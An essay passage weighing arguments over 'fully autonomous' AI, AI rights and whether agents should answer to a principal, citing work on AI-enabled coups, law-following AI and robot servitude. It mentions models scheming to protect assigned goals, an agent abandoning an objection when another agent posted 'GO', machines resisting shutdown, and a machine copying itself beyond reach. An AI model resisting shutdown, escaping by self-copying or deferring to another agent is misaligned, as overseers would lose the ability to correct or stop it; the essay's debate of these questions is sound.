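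Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy differently. They use a three-level scale from 1990, on which a system at the first level achieves set objectives, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it has reached the third level and has no responsible human oversight. This combination of goal autonomy and lack of supervision resembles freedom from a principal, though a company can still have authority over a system it neglects to oversee.

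Adewumi and colleagues first argue that an AI that replaced its assigned goal might choose one that threatened humanity. They cite Totschnig for the possibility, and experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) as evidence that it has already happened. But in most of those experiments, the researchers gave a model a goal, and some models then schemed to pursue or protect it. Protecting an assigned goal is nearly the opposite of replacing it. Adewumi and colleagues also say that weapons without responsible oversight could threaten humanity at the second level, before the weapons set their own objectives. If so, a system doesn't need goal autonomy to pose the danger they fear most, and the lack of oversight matters more.

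Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted AI to become fully autonomous. Adewumi and colleagues reply that the proposal relies on existing machine learning methods and would share those methods' faults. Riesen (2022) made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues ask whose laws these would be and how anyone would check the weapons' reliability. This is a good reply, because the case for such weapons depends on their reliability, which somebody would have to demonstrate.

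Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on a ban, though others might want to lift it once AI improves. They argue that some of their reasons don't expire. For example, AI that learns from human data can pick up faults such as prejudice and deception, which people have never outgrown. But the same reasoning would imply that every adult needs a permanent supervisor, since people have these faults themselves, and few would accept that conclusion.

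### Less supervision and bad principals

The most practical argument on the other side is that supervision takes time and effort and sometimes defeats its purpose. A blind person halfway down a staircase can't wait for a stranger to approve each instruction. An office worker who has to approve five hundred actions a day will probably stop reading them, so the company keeps the burden of supervision but gets little of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also spare customers the effects of an employee's hunger or bad mood, but add that language models are inconsistent in other ways.

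These are all gains from operational autonomy. A user can have them and keep the right to stop the agent.

A more troubling argument is that a perfectly obedient machine would also obey a criminal or a dictator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which obedient machines would have done, and the coup soon collapsed.

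This is a strong reason to build AI systems that refuse some orders. OpenAI's hard rules already require its models to refuse certain requests from developers and users, but they protect less against whoever controls OpenAI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents obey the law even when their principals tell them not to. Governments could also let outside inspectors examine how companies train their models. None of these measures would free a system from its principal, since a system can refuse some orders and still answer to whoever gives them.

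The argument supports freedom from a principal only if a machine should also be able to resist people who try to stop it or take its task away. Suppose people order such machines to shut down 1,000 times, and 10 of these orders come from criminals who have seized control. If the machines resist every order they judge illegitimate, and they judge correctly 90% of the time, they resist 9 of the 10 illegitimate orders but also 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. Even if they judged correctly 99% of the time, they would resist as many legitimate orders as illegitimate ones.

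The numbers are invented, and one successful coup might do more harm than 99 machines that wrongly keep running. Still, people can usually find another way to do a job that a machine wrongly refuses, while they may lose the means of correcting a machine that wrongly resists shutdown.

### Machines made to serve

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if there is a relevant difference between them. They think there could be AI systems that don't differ from people in any relevant way, and that these would deserve the same consideration. It wouldn't matter that the systems owed their existence to their makers, since children owe theirs to their parents, and parents still can't treat them as they like.

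In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss how people should design such a system if they build one. They especially worry that its makers would make it want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for their benefit. They think it should instead appreciate its own worth and be free to explore values other than those its makers gave it. That freedom would be goal autonomy, or close to it.

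Steve Petersen, whose paper clip example Totschnig borrowed, has defended the idea of willing robot servants. If a robot really wants to do the laundry, it gets what it wants by doing it. Its makers didn't frustrate any ambitions, because it had none before they made it. The story of Ernie and the goddess gives Petersen some support, since it is hard to say why a designer's plan should by itself prevent someone from directing his own life.

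Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection is more convincing if the makers also prevent the robot from ever reconsidering. If the robot could reconsider doing laundry and still chose to do it, it would be like a person who enjoys the work. Without that ability, it would be more like a prisoner whose guards keep him drugged and content.

Even then, the argument would show only that nobody should own the robot and that it should be able to resign. It wouldn't show that the robot should have no principal, since people with full rights also work for employers.

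In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people own robots completely and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, which she thinks shouldn't be persons. Since designers decide what a robot is like, she thinks they should build only robots to which nobody owes anything. For example, they can back up a robot's memory so that nobody feels obliged to rescue it from a fire. She also worries that treating robots as persons would divert care from human beings and let people avoid responsibility for what their machines do.

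Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree with Bryson. They advise against building systems whose moral status would be unclear, because people might then give up important human interests for something that has no interests, or mistreat something that does. Unlike her, they also say how to treat an AI that clearly deserved human rights.

Makers can follow Bryson's advice only if they know what they are making. Training has already given AI models goals that nobody asked for. If it could also produce a being with interests, a company might create one without intending to or realising it had. Bryson could reply that this is a reason to engineer systems more carefully. That is good advice, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to treat such a being once it exists.

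### Where the two sides disagree

In much of the dispute over "fully autonomous" AI, the two sides object to different things. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that people can't control, while people who want less supervision mostly object to approving every step. A company that lets an agent work undisturbed for a week, but can stop it at any moment, could satisfy both. The two sides would still disagree about how much testing the company should do first. The right amount depends on the job and on what happens if the agent fails.

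A company that never uses its right to stop an agent loses very little by keeping it, so convenience isn't much of a reason to give it up. The stronger reasons are that the principal might be wicked and that the agent might have its own life to lead. The first depends on whether people should trust the machine's judgement over its principal's when the two conflict. Agents' behaviour in 2026 doesn't inspire much trust. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent dropped its objection because another posted "GO". The second reason depends on whether the machine has interests that someone could unjustly harm. Anyone who thinks machines can't have interests will see nothing unjust in keeping one under authority for ever.

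Some objections to machines without a principal are really objections to machines outside the law. A self-employed plumber has no employer, but she still has to pay for the damage if she floods a kitchen. A machine that nobody directed could likewise answer to the courts, provided it owned enough to pay for the damage it caused and somebody could enforce a judgment against it. The court wouldn't be its principal, because the machine wouldn't be acting on the court's behalf. But if the machine could copy itself to computers that nobody could find, neither a court nor a principal would have any power over it.
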